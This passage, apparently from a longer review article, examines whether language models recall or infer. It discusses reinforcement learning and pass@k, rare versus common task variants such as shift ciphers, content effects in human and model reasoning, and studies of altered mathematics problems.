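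The title's contrast between memorizing and generalizing is also too simple, because performance depends on what a model imitates as well as on the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model's solutions than after reinforcement learning.

### Stronger old abilities or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and researchers use pass@256 to estimate which problems the model can solve at all.

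Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model allowed 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could.

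Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a model solves a common problem 30% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the common one 90% of the time and never solves the rare one. Its average accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. The accuracy gap between the common and rare problems has grown from 28 to 90 percentage points.

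Yue and colleagues found that models failed to produce any correct answer on more problems after training. They did not sort the problems by frequency, so their results do not show that rare tasks suffer most. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Among the hardest GSM8K problems (school-level arithmetic in words) that an original model solved, the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. Raising the number of chains per question from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one.

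In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) similarly conclude that the model already had the knowledge, though their scores followed a different pattern. Training raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, but it made little difference to how well the model's internal activity distinguished sound reasoning from reasoning with planted mistakes. The rise in pass@256 means, however, that reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

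The strongest reply comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They first trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first got better at the simple rules, then combined several of them into single valid steps and reused those steps on new problems. It solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

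Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find short, valid solutions that the original rarely found within 1,024. It is hard to describe this as merely choosing an old solution more often. But the original model already had the simple steps, and the shortcuts emerged only when its earlier training had organized those steps into procedures.

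A model can also learn a task on which its measured success rate is zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve its performance. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and returned to all-or-nothing rewards after about 100 steps. For another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

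The model may have had a small chance of success despite its measured score of zero, since 128 attempts on each of 100 problems could plausibly produce no successes even at a true success rate of about 1 in 4,000. The experiment still shows that rewarding progress can make a nearly impossible task learnable. Easier examples can do the same. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model learned a hard path-finding task after the researchers mixed in easier versions. For a rare cipher, the easier versions could be messages of two or three letters.

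Experiments on combining skills have had less consistent results:

- Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate ways of changing a string, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. It learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones, while next-word prediction on the same data did not have this effect.
- The researchers behind *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.
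- In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well but usually failed when a problem required two of them together.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers rewarded. Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of skills, whereas *OMEGA* rewarded each skill separately. That difference does not explain the conflict with *Select and Improve*, which also rewarded combinations. Its models may have succeeded too rarely to learn.

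Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Their model had already learned problems with up to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On harder problems, it also improved pass@128, but only when it used questions with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally. Common mathematics and programming benchmarks may resemble the problems the model had already learned, while invented tasks may resemble the harder ones.

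The distinction between old and new abilities matters less for frequency gaps, which can shrink even when a model gains no new ability. Suppose a model goes from decoding 0.1% of rot-12 messages to decoding 90%. By the pass@k test it has gained no new ability, since it could already succeed within a few thousand attempts, but nearly all of its gap with rot-13 could have disappeared.

### What small models can show about commercial ones

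A model learns nothing from a group without any success. This follows from the scoring formula, so it applies to a model of any size trained this way with all-or-nothing rewards. The thresholds are much less likely to apply to models of other sizes. The threshold of 35 successful groups comes from models with at most 85 million parameters, and that of 1% exposure from models with 100 million. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test larger language models or ones trained for unusually long on their data.

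Commercial training also has stages that these experiments leave out or simplify. Between next-word prediction and reinforcement learning, many developers train the model on selected problems and solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with both this stage and reinforcement learning did better on their hardest problems than models trained with reinforcement learning alone, using the same computation. A company could use this stage to give a model its first examples of rare tasks, and outsiders would not know.

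The task frequencies in reinforcement learning questions are even harder to know, because they need not match those of the web. A program can generate rot-12 messages as easily as rot-13 ones and check the answers automatically. Training on all 25 shifts equally could close the performance gap between rot-13 and the other shifts, even though the web contains far more rot-13, while training only on rot-13 could widen it.

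A model has to rely on transfer for tasks that its developer did not include in RL training, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers and new forms of solution, though some forms remained difficult. Sun and colleagues found that models transferred well to harder versions of familiar programming problems but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution. A new shift cipher should be an easier case, since the model only has to count a different number of places along the same alphabet.

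## What a frequency gap shows about recall and inference

Training with rewards can shrink a frequency gap, but researchers disagree about what a remaining gap means. Some take it as evidence that a model recalls solutions rather than reasoning. Others think the model does reason but makes mistakes, or reasons best about what it has practised. Each view can explain why a model scores lower on a rare variant, so the size of the gap does little to show which is right. The kind of mistake the model makes is often better evidence.

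### The argument from a gap to recall

In her October 2024 essay *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why models are tested on rare variants of a task. Someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not just 23 + 37, and can quickly learn to add in another number base. A model that had only memorized patterns would fail on problems too different from its training data.

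When a model does worse on a rare variant, the argument that it relies on recall has four premises:

1. The model is less accurate on the rare variant than on the common one.
2. The two variants need the same procedure and are equally difficult.
3. A model that always applied a general procedure would do equally well on both.
4. A model that does not apply a general procedure is recalling answers or methods.

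If all four are true, the model relies on recall at least some of the time. It could still work out other answers by reasoning.

A model's score on the rare variant is better evidence of whether it relies on recall or inference than the gap between variants. In the planning tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and none in the renamed Mystery version, while o1-preview solved 98% and 53%. The gaps are similar, at 55 and 45 percentage points. But pure recall would produce Claude's scores, while o1-preview must have had some other way to solve about half of the renamed problems, unless it had seen them in training.

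### Competing views of what models do

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) defend the view that models mostly retrieve, and argue that even leading reasoning models recite familiar solution methods instead of reasoning about the given problem. Some of the best support for the view that models mostly retrieve comes from tests by Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, in which ordinary models scored near zero on Mystery Blocksworld.

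Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy argue for a mixture of recall and inference. They concluded from their cipher experiments that a chain of thought is "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning". Research on the internal workings of models also gives some support for a mixture. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues, who traced the parts of a network involved in logic problems. They found mechanisms that work regardless of a problem's content, but these were entangled with the model's knowledge of the world.

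Another view is that models do infer, but less reliably with unfamiliar material. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues suggest in their 2022 preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that abstract reasoning may be a "graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models. Webb, Holyoak and Lu go further in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), arguing that GPT-4 could reason by analogy with unfamiliar material and that its failures came from trouble with counting. Both papers concern models that predate reasoning training, so they support this view of current models only indirectly.

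### Familiar content and human reasoning

People also reason better about familiar things, so this pattern alone does not show that a system does not reason. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five ordinary language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

One of their tasks used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The question is whether the conclusion follows, regardless of whether it is true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give two examples with the same faulty form:

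- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

Neither conclusion follows, but the first argument is easier to accept because roses are flowers. In an earlier experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. In their own tests, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed.

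They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 breaks it. Many people choose D and 3 instead. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In one study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions.

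Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models did better with realistic rules than with abstract ones, although the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the five models. Most people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the abstract ones. So taking longer did not clearly remove the effect of familiarity, though slower people may have differed in ability or effort.

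This is a good objection to the premise that a reasoner would do equally well on both variants. But it does not show that the models reasoned, because similar scores can have different causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models might have copied human errors from their training text. The human results are also a closer parallel for output probability than for task frequency. A believable conclusion resembles a likely answer, but the results do not show that people who can count back 13 letters struggle to count back 12.

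Belief still affects newer models, but apparently much less in the strongest ones. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, and 12 did better when logic and belief agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and reached 46.9 in one model, but was under 2 in the strongest models.

The size of those gaps is uncertain because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. Half of their 160 syllogisms used such words, as in "All blargs are zimons". A model that called too many of these syllogisms invalid would therefore seem to be influenced by belief, even though nobody has beliefs about invented things.

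Working step by step does not reliably solve the problem in ordinary models. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought often had the same bias as direct answers, even with a prompt to ignore plausibility. The chains were limited to 512 tokens, so this is weak evidence about models that reason at length.

### Practice and equal scores

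A model could follow the same procedure on both variants but make fewer mistakes on the one it had practised. In a hypothetical 80-step task, a model that gets 0.1% of steps wrong on the common variant and 1% wrong on the rare one would solve 92% of the common problems (0.999^80) and 45% of the rare ones (0.99^80). The gap would be 47 points even though the model applied the procedure every time.

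Anyone who attributes the frequency gap to practised inference needs to say which steps benefit from practice. All shift ciphers use the same alphabet, so practice at moving from one letter to the next should help with every shift. A model could get better at rot-13 in particular by learning to go straight from f to s, but it would then have memorized a letter pair, which makes practised inference hard to distinguish from recall.

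It is also hard to establish that the common and rare versions of a task are equally difficult. The test with descending numbers showed that sorting in reverse was not generally harder for GPT-4, but few tasks have such a natural control. In chess and esoteric programming languages, the rare material was probably harder too. A gap there could come from a model that reasons equally well about common and rare problems but makes more errors on hard ones.

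Equal scores are no easier to interpret, because they can come from a ceiling effect or from training that covered the rare variant too. There are 25 shifts and 26 letters, so a table of 650 letter pairs could decode every shift cipher. A model that memorized this table would score the same on rot-12 and rot-13 without a general rule for counting along the alphabet.

One way to test for a general rule is to shuffle the alphabet and show the new order in the prompt. Twenty-six letters have about 4 × 10^26 possible orders, far too many to memorize.

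### Shuffled alphabets and code execution

Critics of Webb and colleagues' earlier work, including Mitchell, had already tested models on analogies that used shuffled alphabets. Suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "t n j r" should become "t n j q", because the last letter moves one place along. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the normal one, and the critics took this as a sign that the models depended on similarity to their training data.

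Webb and colleagues replied that these problems also require finding a letter's position in a list, which involves counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as human participants, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's wrong answers in one of the critics' studies. Such errors are hard to explain as repeated training text.

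The experiment does not isolate the effect of code, though. Webb and colleagues prompted ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from the chain of thought. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, and when it refused to answer, they reran it until it did.

Even so, the result illustrates how a gap can disappear without any change to the model. GPT-5.4 likewise solved nearly all the problems in rare programming languages once it could run and revise its code. A model that writes a correct program for a rare task has identified the right procedure, even if it cannot carry out the steps reliably in text, which counts against the claim that it can only recall answers. But looking up a position in a list is one of the most common things programs do, so the model may have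 recalled how to write the code.

### Altered versions of known mathematics problems

Researchers can look for recall in a model's errors by altering well-known mathematics problems. If a small change to a problem changes its answer, a model that gives the original answer may have relied on memory.

If a model answers an altered problem with the original problem's answer, that error can be much stronger evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy. Suppose 2% of errors caused by ordinary slips match the original answer, compared with 50% of errors caused by recall. A matching error then favours recall over a slip by 25 to 1. A drop in accuracy alone would favour neither explanation if the altered problem was also harder.

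In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection based on American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem. The original method still worked on the simple version, but a small change in wording made it fail on the hard one. Both versions had a different answer from the original.

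The table shows accuracy on each version and how many errors on the hard version repeated the original problem's answer. The first three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Errors giving the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
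| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

The simple version is the fairer test for a frequency gap because it needs the same method as the published problem. The reasoning models did about equally well on the two versions, while GPT-4o lost 5 points on the simple one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6. This suggests that the reasoning models did not depend much on having seen the exact problems, although scores above 90% could hide a small effect.

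Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 14.3 points from the original to the hard version, o1-preview lost 15.4 and o1-mini lost 15.8. These losses are weak evidence of recall, because the students deliberately made the hard versions harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later study of altered problems, also notes that the changes made the problems more complex.

In 6% to 16% of their errors on the hard version, the reasoning models gave the original answer. GPT-4o gave the original answer on 14 of the 279 problems, and o1-mini on 9. These answers were a larger share of o1-mini's errors (15%, compared with 8% for GPT-4o) because it made far fewer errors of other kinds.

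Counting matching answers can miss some recall. One original problem asked for all the integers satisfying an equation, and the hard version asked for only the smallest integer satisfying a similar one. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13 but gave both instead of just 10. In 20 more attempts, it answered correctly 15 times and made the same mistake the other five. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. With so few cases, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

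A model can also give the original problem's answer without recalling it. In another original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. The middle person presents second in only a third of cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12. It may have remembered the original, but someone who had never seen it could make the same mistake by ignoring the order.

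Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the hard version. With this example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed without it, but it also got 24 wrong that it had solved before. The researchers attribute the new failures to the example misleading the model. Some could be ordinary variation between attempts. The model also did slightly better with the original problem as its example (78.5%) than with an unrelated one (76.0%).

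### Simple problems with a changed condition

The drops in *Recitation over Reasoning* are much larger. Yan and colleagues collected simple puzzles and school problems in Chinese and changed a few words so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, and the correct answer is that they never meet.

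The table shows average scores on 158 pairs of text problems, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the last column, the prompt also said that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
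| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

Longer reasoning did not help Claude with the altered problems, but it raised the same model's score on the respelled language puzzles from 30% to 44%. This may be because a respelled puzzle looks unfamiliar, so the model has to work it out, while an altered school problem looks like one it already knows how to solve.

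A model might also have noticed the change but taken it for a typing error, since asking when two cars will meet implies that they do. The added instruction, which guarantees that the problem is correct, was meant to rule this out. It raised o1's score by 11 points, but o1 still scored far lower than on the original problems. The instruction is a poor test for the 32 problems that have no solution, because the guarantee could discourage a model from answering that a problem cannot be solved.

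Yan and colleagues also chose original problems that leading models could already solve, which makes a large drop more likely. The scores do not show how many wrong answers came from reusing the original solution.

A model that answered 2.3 hours would have recalled a method rather than an answer. It would have chosen the calculation because the problem looked familiar, then carried it out on the new numbers. This is a failure of reasoning, but a narrower one than reciting a stored answer. Yan and colleagues did not allow their annotators to change only the numbers, because models handle such changes well.

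### What each account predicts

A model that mixes recall with inference should score higher on common variants, but so should one that only infers and improves with practice. Accuracy alone therefore cannot separate the two explanations, but their errors should differ. If a model only infers, it should make more mistakes on rare problems because it has had less practice with them, but its wrong answers should not favour the solution to the common version. The errors in *MATH-Perturb* fit a mixture better, as do GPT-4's cipher results. In *MATH-Perturb*, some errors repeat the original problem's answer or the form of its question, while many others are ordinary mistakes.

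Token counts are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence because a longer chain of thought can have several causes. The predictions below assume that the common and rare variants are equally difficult.

| Account | Accuracy | Errors | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure recall | High on common variants, near zero on rare ones | Answers or methods from familiar problems | No steady relation to the number of steps |
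| Noisy inference | Equal on both variants, and lower with more steps | Slips, with no preference for a familiar answer | Equal on both variants, and higher with more steps |
| Noisy inference that improves with practice | Higher on common variants | The same kinds of slips on both, but more on rare variants | Higher on rare variants if the model checks more |
| Mixture of recall and inference | Higher on common variants, but well above zero on rare ones | Slips on both, plus familiar answers when a rare problem resembles a known one | Higher on rare variants, where the model has no memorized shortcut |
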